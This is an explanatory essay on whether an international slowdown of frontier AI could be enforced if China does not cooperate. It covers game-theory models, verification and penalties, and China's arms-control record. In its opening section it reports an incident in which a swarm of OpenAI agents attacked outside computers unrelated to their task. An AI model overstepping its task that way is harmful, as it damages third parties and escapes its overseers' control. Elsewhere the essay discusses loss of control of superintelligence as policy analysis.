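# Could an international slowdown of AI be enforced if China is unwilling to cooperate?

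## The argument that China makes a slowdown unenforceable

An international slowdown of AI is a proposed arrangement in which several states, including the United States and China, would limit how fast the most advanced AI systems gain in capability. No such arrangement exists, but the idea has circulated since at least 2023, and in 2026 many of the people who build these systems took it up, among them Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply as a result. The second was that in the summer a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, a rival company, had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

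Many people find such reasons persuasive but still reject a slowdown because they expect China to refuse it or to cheat. American companies, they argue, would then have given up their lead for nothing. This objection combines claims about China's intentions with claims about what satellites, inspectors and sanctions can achieve, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

### What a slowdown would limit

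A slowdown, or "pacing", is a deliberate limit on how fast the capabilities of frontier AI increase. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work to surpass them. A pause is the extreme case, which stops the increase for a time. People in this debate often argue against a pause when their opponents have proposed something milder. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a waiting period instead. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures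 Project, defines pacing differently, as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a slowdown could leave most work alone and hold back only the most powerful systems, perhaps for years.

A treaty could not easily limit capability itself, because tests of it go out of date within months and a developer learns how capable a model is only after training it. Most proposals therefore limit an input, usually compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI. Compute is easier to monitor than the other main inputs, data and algorithms, which are information that anyone can copy and no inspector can count. It requires specialised chips that very few factories can make, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. A limit could apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a single training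 run, to a country's stock of chips, or to power supply. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, by comparing each chip with one Nvidia H100. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse cap would cause a significant delay. However, better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, so nobody can say in advance how much a fixed limit on compute would slow progress.

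### What enforcement means between states

Courts and police enforce rules within a country, but no court can compel the United States or China. Enforcement between great powers therefore means making it more advantageous to keep an agreement than to break it, through the chance of detection, the penalties that follow, and the benefits a cheater loses.

A simple inequality shows how these parts fit together. Let *G* be what a state gains from a breach that the other side discovers too late, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it early, and *p* the probability of an early catch. Cheating is a bad bet when

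*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain from cheating (*G*) equals the loss from being caught, the other side needs a better than 50% chance of catching the cheat to deter it. If the gain is three times the loss, it needs a better than 75% chance. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows *G* for advanced AI, but the inequality shows that enforcement need not be perfect and that stiffer penalties can make up for weaker detection, within limits.

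Breakout time is how long a cheating party needs, from its first breach, to gain an advantage that the other party cannot undo. Detection is "early" if detection and response together take less time than that.

Verification is the part of enforcement that determines *p*. It means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It is mutual when each party can check the other, so that neither has to rely on the other's word. Distrust of China is therefore a reason to want verification, and does not by itself prove that an agreement must fail. In a reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute says that verification of frontier AI should draw on decades of arms control and be designed to work during periods of rivalry and low trust.

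### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case against a slowdown runs as follows.

1. A slowdown without China fails. If only the United States and its allies slow down, Chinese developers overtake them, and the dangerous systems arrive anyway from another source.
2. China would not agree to a slowdown.
3. If China did agree, it would not keep its word.
4. The other parties could not see Chinese cheating in time.
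5. Even if they saw a breach in time, they could not answer it effectively.

The conclusion is that an international slowdown cannot be enforced, and that the United States should not attempt one.

Every version of the argument needs premise 1, yet that premise on its own defeats nothing. If it is false, Washington and its allies can slow down whatever Beijing does. If it is true, all that follows is that China has to be part of the arrangement. Premise 2 is the only one of the remaining four that finishes the job without further help, because a negotiated slowdown that needs China cannot happen without China's agreement. Premise 3 falls short. A party that means to cheat may still comply if the other side would catch it and make it pay, so premise 3 needs the support of premise 4 or premise 5. In compact form, the argument succeeds if

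1 and (2 or (3 and (4 or 5))).

A defender of a slowdown can therefore defeat the argument by refuting premise 1. A defender who can't do that has to refute premise 2 and also either premise 3 or both premises 4 and 5.

The formula oversimplifies how premises 3 and 4 interact. By the inequality above, a state's willingness to comply depends partly on whether others can detect a violation and respond to it. Premise 3 is therefore not only about China's character, and better verification would weaken it as well as premise 4. Premise 4 can also create an assurance problem that undermines an agreement even when premise 3 is false. Suppose both governments prefer mutual restraint, but neither can see into the other's data centres. Each then has reason to fear being the only one to hold back, and may refuse to sign or quietly hedge.

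Premise 2 rules out only a slowdown that China consents to, so China could still be constrained without agreeing to it. The United States already tries to slow Chinese AI this way through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad.

Nothing in the argument applies only to China. Chinese officials can substitute the United States for China in premises 2 to 5 and ask whether Washington would agree to a slowdown, whether it would keep the agreement under a new president, whether Beijing could detect a violation inside an American company, and what Beijing could do about it.

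### Who holds which premises

Few people in the 2026 debate assert all five. President Trump is the best-known opponent of a slowdown, but his position only partly matches the argument above. The day after Amodei published his essay on 12 September, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. He added on Truth Social, his social network, that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres, in a post reproduced in Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!* This is premise 1 with the highest possible stakes, which implies that *G* in the inequality is enormous. But Trump also rejects the argument's starting point, that a slowdown would be desirable. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the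 fear of AI "a hoax". By late November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, while conceding that "we have to watch it". An American refusal would end a negotiation just as a Chinese one would, so for now premise 2 describes Washington's stated position at least as well as it describes Beijing.

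Other American officials have made remarks closer to premise 1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Representative John Moolenaar told a House hearing that it was "essential" to keep "a decisive lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Neither remark is about whether anyone could verify an agreement.

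The bluntest versions of premises 3 to 5 appear in less official sources. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a post on a private blog, calls it "national suicide" to depend on an enemy to honour an agreement on AI weapons, and asks how anyone would detect a violation before suffering its results. It points out that instruments of the 1950s could detect a nuclear test, whereas careful AI developers work behind firewalls and on machines cut off from any network. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a newspaper column, puts premise 4 more precisely, arguing that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering questions about recipes. This seems right, and it is probably the most serious of the technical objections. It establishes that observers cannot verify a speed limit from outside, but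 it does not settle whether inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building could.

Amodei takes a position between the two camps. He proposes three steps, which he says need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate "to the extent this is possible", taking into account the difficulty of verifying compliance.

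Amodei accepts premise 1 almost without reservation. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the rule that follows from it, which is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. His answer to premises 2 and 4 depends on the size of the agreement. According to The Indian Express, he considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify, but he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and work up from there. This approach became a ladder of four levels. Meanwhile, he would tighten export controls because he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

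That theory is open to doubt. Beijing's first public response was to complain of "fearmongering", and Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a closing window, which might provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter. He also challenges premise 1. Different countries may lead in model benchmarks, cyber offence, robotics and manufacturing, so "China gets ahead" has no clear meaning until someone names the capability and what it would allow China to do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer raises a similar doubt, remarking that nobody really won the electricity race. These criticisms weaken the slogan more than the premise, which requires only one capability in which a Chinese lead would be intolerable, or one dangerous system that China would build if others held back.

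The most direct challenge to the argument came from inside the companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Willison, a software developer and widely read blogger, later put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it does not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories thus accept something close to premise 4 as a description of the present, but treat it as a problem for engineers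 and diplomats to solve. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has turned the request into a recommendation that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

The letter also rests on premise 1, since its signatories argue that no single company or country can slow AI development alone. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, finds this too convenient. If a company's unreleased models are frightening enough to justify slowing down, he wrote, it should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The strength of that argument, for a company or a country, depends on how close the nearest rival is.

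### How far apart American and Chinese AI are

Most published estimates put China six to 18 months behind the United States. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Chinese models were six months behind, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American model after roughly six to 18 months. PolitiFact collected both estimates. In September 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, put the gap at "nanoseconds". In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, or more than a few months ahead of one another, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

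| Date | Source of the estimate | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 6 months |
| January 2026 | Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | 6 to 18 months |
| November 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

All four estimates are judgements made without a common method, and three come from heads of companies with a commercial interest in the answer. The difference between Sheehan's range and Amodei's is therefore not good evidence that the gap has narrowed.

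They also leave out much that matters to premise 1. A lag in months compares only models that outsiders can see, and companies on either side may be holding back stronger ones. Anthropic, for example, stopped the general release of new frontier models in November. The lag also doesn't count chips, so it doesn't show how many copies of a model each country could run at once, or how fast either could expand in a crisis. The rate of progress can change too. If AI is speeding up its own development, a six-month lead is a larger gap in capability now than it was two years ago.

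Perhaps most important, the lag does not show how fast Chinese developers would move if the Americans ahead of them slowed down. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale by "distillation", which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. To the extent that the accusation is true, part of China's speed depends on American models, so an American slowdown would slow China too. The American lead would then last longer than one would estimate by subtracting the length of the slowdown from the current lag.

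Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". Six weeks is between about a tenth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. Amodei hopes pacing will add "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If his estimate of the lead is right, the United States cannot gain that much time alone without breaking his rule, unless the lead grows first or an American slowdown also slows China.

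## When restraint serves both sides

Under Premise 1, each month of slowdown shortens a lead by one month. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks reasoning this way: the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Distillation is one reason to doubt this premise, because it makes the speed of China's progress depend partly on America's.

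*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, or "draft". Besides distilling American models, they can copy methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. But American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The difference of about six months is a rough measure of how much drafting shortens the lag.

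If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months by these figures. American companies could then give up half their compute and lose only about a quarter of the 13 months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might not shrink it at all, since the followers would have to wait too. AI Futures Project likewise argues that slower American companies would have less advanced algorithms to steal.

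This weakens premise 1 for a slowdown of some months, but much less for a slowdown of years. Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models until they caught up, and would then continue at their own pace. American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from learning from their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that holds, the American lead should grow, but a later American slowdown would do less to slow China. A long slowdown therefore probably does need China's cooperation, so it matters whether China would have any reason to want one.

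### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance problem

Game theorists write such choices as a table of payoffs. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side still does better by breaking it. People who think China would never agree to a slowdown, or would cheat on one, usually have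 payoffs like these in mind.

The table leaves out the main reason for slowing down, which is the risk that people lose control of the AI they build. Suppose any race carries a 20% chance of this, and each government counts it as a loss of 10 points. Each country then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, no matter which of them races. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs wherever at least one country races gives a different game.

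| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If China restrains itself, the United States now does better by restraining itself too (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (0 rather than −1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone. This is the assurance problem, in which only doubt about the other side prevents restraint.

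In this example, restraint becomes the better response to a rival's restraint once the expected loss exceeds 1 point, which is what a country gains by racing alone. If a government is unsure what its rival will do, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival holds back is greater than 1 divided by the expected loss. The government needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back if the expected loss is 2 points, and more than 25% confident if it is 4.

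Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion in general terms. They call the situation a trust dilemma, and argue that a mutual race would be so bad that even verification that was far from perfect could sustain an agreement. They argue against racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state's armed forces. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, losing control of it would be fatal to its owner as well, and rivals would have reason to go to war to stop the project.

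They also show why fear of disaster alone isn't enough to produce restraint. Suppose the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, since a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%.

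### A model with four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice when the two rivals are unequal. It is a preprint that has not undergone peer review, written mainly by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control and ruins both. A state that pauses moves more slowly and takes no such risk. Four parameters determine what happens:

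- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all, and makes the result of the race less predictable.

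Different values lead to four cases, which the paper calls worlds. In Safe Harmony, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race, even if both states know that it may end in ruin. In Trust, which is the assurance problem, either a mutual pause or a mutual race can be stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses, but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

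The condition for the laggard to join a leader that pauses is

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1,

where *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. *P* is 50% for level rivals and approaches 100% as the gap widens. The laggard is harder to persuade when the prize is larger, when cutting corners buys more speed, and when it is further behind. Working through the preprint's formulas gives these values of *C*:

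| Setting | Level rivals: a mutual pause can last | Level rivals: a mutual pause is the only outcome | Very wide lead: the laggard joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

In the first row, evenly matched rivals are in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. A smaller prize or more doubt about the technology halves the cost *C* at which a pause can last.

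Whether 1.6 is a high bar depends on how bad a government thinks catastrophe would be compared with defeat. When the winner takes all, *C* is how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, divided by how much better victory is than defeat. A government that expects uncontrolled AI to cause human extinction, and defeat to mean living under foreign dominance, will probably put *C* well above 1.6. If it considers catastrophe and defeat equally bad, *C* is zero, and evenly matched rivals who share this view will race.

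Katzke and Futerman give the two equal weight in their example and still expect cooperation to be possible. The two papers differ because they consider different agreements. Under Katzke and Futerman's agreement, nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody is defeated. In the preprint's model, a pause only makes development safer, and one side still wins afterwards. A slowdown that only postpones the finish is closer to the preprint's case, so it probably needs either a larger shared fear or some promise to the loser.

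The result also depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose to cover a wider class of disasters than human extinction, including permanent loss of control. They say that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, although The New Indian Express calls the 15% figure a survey median. With 5% in the formula, the lowest value of *C* at which evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

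The authors think that the perceived danger of AI is rising, which makes a pause more feasible. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, mostly in Western countries, but it is weaker evidence about the two governments that would have to sign. Both would have to be worried enough to agree to a pause, and President Trump does not seem to be.

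### When keeping an agreement pays

After signing an agreement, each government can still cheat in secret. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the earlier inequality, *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*), which compares the gain from a missed breach with the loss from one caught in time.

If a cheat gains 60 points when undetected (*G*) and loses 40 when caught (*L*), compliance requires a chance of detection (*p*) above 60 / 100 = 0.6. If the actual chance is 50%, the cheat can expect to gain 30 − 20 = 10 points, which puts the agreement at risk. If *L* rises to 90, the required chance falls to 60 / 150 = 0.4, and at the same 50% chance of detection the cheat can expect to lose 15 points.

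Verification, such as letting inspectors into data centres, raises *p*. Penalties, which could include the loss of trade, raise *L*. Shared benefits lower *G*, because a country has less to gain from winning alone if it already receives much of what the other side's AI produces. With *L* at 90, cutting *G* from 60 to 30 lowers the required chance of detection to 25%. Lowering *W* in the Leuven preprint has much the same effect.

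An essay published on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, explains why *G* may be so large. Winning the race could bring unassailable military dominance, and coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. Sharing the benefits would make second place easier to bear, but the winner could use its dominance to stop sharing whenever it liked. So the sharing would have to begin while both sides still had leverage, and in a form the leader could not easily take back.

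The danger of losing control also lowers *G*, because racing in secret carries that danger too. If a hidden breach is worth 60 points but carries a risk that the government counts as a loss of 20, *G* is 40. With *L* at 90, the other side then needs only a 31% chance of catching the breach to deter it. If the government counts the risk as a loss of more than 60, it has no reason to cheat even when nobody is watching. Verification would still be useful, because the other side cannot see how much weight the government gives the risk.

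### Does a lead help or hinder an agreement?

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead gives him a reason to keep that lead "as large as possible", a phrase from his essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. His company, Anthropic, made the case at greater length a few months earlier in *2028* (2026), which calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic thinks these measures could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to skip safety work, and that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. Outside the company, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for extending the lead, both to gain time and to have more leverage in negotiations.

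The Leuven preprint supports the point about neck-and-neck races, because Preemption is most likely between level rivals, but it does not support the idea that a bigger lead makes China more willing to join. A New Indian Express column places Amodei's plan in the Subversion world, where the leader slows down, expects the laggard to keep racing, and tries to take away its chips. The column argues that Subversion ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't achieve this. The formula above supports this, because chip controls widen the gap, which raises *P* and moves the level of fear at which the laggard would join from 1.6 towards 4.2. If the winner takes all, a country that is far behind gets almost nothing from a mutual pause, so racing is its only chance.

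The leader may still accept subversion. In the preprint's first setting, a mutual race ends in catastrophe 15% of the time. A leader that would win 95% of contests on equal terms still wins about 81% if it pauses alone while the laggard races. The risk of catastrophe is then 15% of the remaining 19%, or about 3%. If the leader would win only 80% of contests on equal terms, the same policy leaves a risk of about 8%. A wide lead therefore supports slowing down without China, but gives little reason to expect China to sign an agreement.

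Qian, who researches AI regulation at the institute GovAI, objects that nobody says how large a lead is enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, no one had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If so, the slowdown may never start. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is already about two to three times the present gap. Using a lead both as time to work on safety and as leverage over China also creates a tension, because a country that uses up its lead has less leverage left.

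Washington could use its lead to bring China into an agreement if it were willing to give up some of that lead, for example by relaxing chip controls in return for limits it could verify. China would then gain something by joining. Washington couldn't make this trade if its policy were to keep the lead as large as possible whatever China did.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe, so the other responds in kind and both end up worse off, even if neither intends aggression. Anthropic describes a large American lead as protection against authoritarian power. Chinese planners may see that lead as a threat because they cannot be sure how a future American government would use it. They may also see pacing itself as a threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes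 on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily wrote that one aim of Amodei's proposal was "to blunt China's AI advance".

The worst result would be a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or still think they can win. Chinese officials read the American debate, and the largest data centres in the world would be hard to hide. Avoiding war would therefore depend on China thinking it could still win, and a very wide American lead would end that belief. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Bauschard shares this concern.

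These warnings are conjectures, and no one knows how large a lead would provoke China to act, if any would. The Cairo Review itself records only economic retaliation so far. The United States began its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and by May 2025 China had responded with costly restrictions on exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Still, the possibility of an attack counts against the view that a larger lead always makes the United States safer.

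### What the models leave out

The tables and the preprint treat each country as one player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, noting that an American governing party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term position. Companies also have their own interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a version of the dilemma among American companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises about the future of AI, found that races can start between companies alone, especially when governments don't intervene. The New Indian Express reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the President to oppose a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench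 the three leading labs, and the proposal failed. Even a government that sincerely wants a slowdown might therefore fail to impose one at home.

The models also assume that each side knows the payoffs, but neither government knows how far ahead or behind it is, or what superintelligence would be worth. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain. Earlier work similarly found that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous. If this is right, inspectors should confirm that a country is keeping to the limit but reveal as little as possible about how close it is to a breakthrough.

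Different beliefs about the risk would do more damage. Suppose Washington thinks loss of control is a fantasy, so its payoffs are those in the first table above, while Beijing's are those in the second. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it expects Washington to race. One sceptical government, in either country, is enough to produce a race, and at present Washington is the more openly sceptical. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

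It is also unclear whether China thinks it is in a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting that idea. That may be true of the two governments, but Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. If Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power, it has less to gain from cheating than American sceptics suppose, but perhaps also less reason to accept inspections meant to prevent superintelligence.

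In the Leuven preprint, each state can only race or pause completely. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety. They guess that this would be rational only under very specific circumstances. This option is close to what Amodei means by pacing, and nobody has yet worked out when it would be stable.

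## China's record in arms control

Many sceptics think China could not be trusted to keep a slowdown agreement even if it signed one. China's record in arms control is a good test of this, because China has made arms control promises for four decades and the United States has closely monitored whether it keeps them.

Until the 1980s China rejected most arms control, which it saw as a way for the two superpowers to protect their monopoly. Between 1984 and 1997 it joined the treaties on biological, nuclear and chemical weapons and signed a ban on nuclear tests. It has never accepted a limit on the number of its warheads or missiles. This record provides a good deal of evidence on how China treats bans and export pledges, but very little on how it would treat an AI slowdown, which would cap its own strength.

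### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1992, almost 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, as one of five recognised nuclear powers. The five promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons, to export nuclear material only where international inspectors can check its use, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They do not have to open their own weapons sites to inspectors. China lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian facilities that China has chosen, and in 2002 it became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. The United States did so in 2009.

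The nuclear chapter of the U.S. Department of State's annual *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) assesses Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria under the NPT, but not China. This omission is only weak evidence that China has complied with the treaty, because the report mainly covers 2024 and some findings may appear only in secret annexes.

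Inspectors have checked China most thoroughly under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and the United States both ratified in April 1997. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and admit inspectors to declared industrial sites. China declared former production plants but no remaining stockpile of its own. Inspectors have since made several hundred visits to China, including some to sites where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons in the Second World War. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site that another member has not declared, but none ever has. The inspections therefore show that China's declared sites match its declarations, but they provide much less evidence about anything it might have left out.

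The United States has weaknesses in its own record under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, and a 1998 law lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In November 2024, the United States also told the convention's members that it was concerned about Chinese interest in toxins and in drugs that could serve as weapons.

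An inspection has also cleared China. In 1993 American officials claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American experts present, and the search turned up none of the chemicals. Washington did not apologise, and Chinese officials still bring it up. The case gives them a reason to distrust American intelligence, but it also shows why a government that is keeping its word might want inspectors.

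The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. China joined in 1984 and has filed the voluntary annual reports since 1989. The State Department believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it continued for several years after China had promised to have none. According to the Department, the programme turned ricin, botulinum toxin and the agents of anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia into weapons. China has never acknowledged any of this, and the Department says it doesn't have enough information to determine whether China has got rid of the programme. It also has concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. The Department hasn't accused China of a "violation", the word it uses for Russia and North Korea, and reports only "concerns".

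If the American assessment is right, this is the most serious known case of China breaking an arms control treaty, and the treaty had no way to verify compliance. The United States is partly responsible for that, because in 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets.

### Exports to Pakistan

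China's export promises have a worse reputation, mostly because of Pakistan. Before China joined the NPT, it helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb, and American officials believe it provided a weapon design. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for a laboratory closed to international inspectors. American intelligence discovered the sale, and the United States considered sanctions. In May 1996 China promised to give no more help to facilities outside international safeguards, and the United States imposed no sanctions.

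China then turned the promise into law, issuing rules on nuclear exports in 1997 and on dual-use nuclear goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in 1998. It also promised the Clinton administration not to start new nuclear projects in Iran, and seems to have largely kept that promise. In return, the United States put into effect an agreement that let American companies sell nuclear technology to China.

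In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell reactors to countries such as Pakistan that keep some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. It later built two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, saying that a deal from before 2004 covered them, but the United States disagreed. International inspectors have access to these reactors, so the sale was less dangerous than China's earlier sale of magnets for Pakistan's uranium centrifuges. The United States had also weakened the rule in 2008 by persuading the group to make an exception for India.

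China's missile exports followed a more repetitive pattern. The relevant standard is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. According to the U.S. Department of State, the guidelines have no regime-wide provisions for verification.

- In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. China promised in writing in early 1992 to follow the guidelines, and Washington lifted the sanctions.
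- In 1993 Washington imposed sanctions again, over parts for the M-11 missile. China argued that the M-11's range was too short for the guidelines to apply. In 1994 it promised not to export missiles that met the threshold, and Washington lifted the sanctions again.
- In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and Washington waived penalties for past transfers. In September 2001 it punished another Chinese company for supplying Pakistan.
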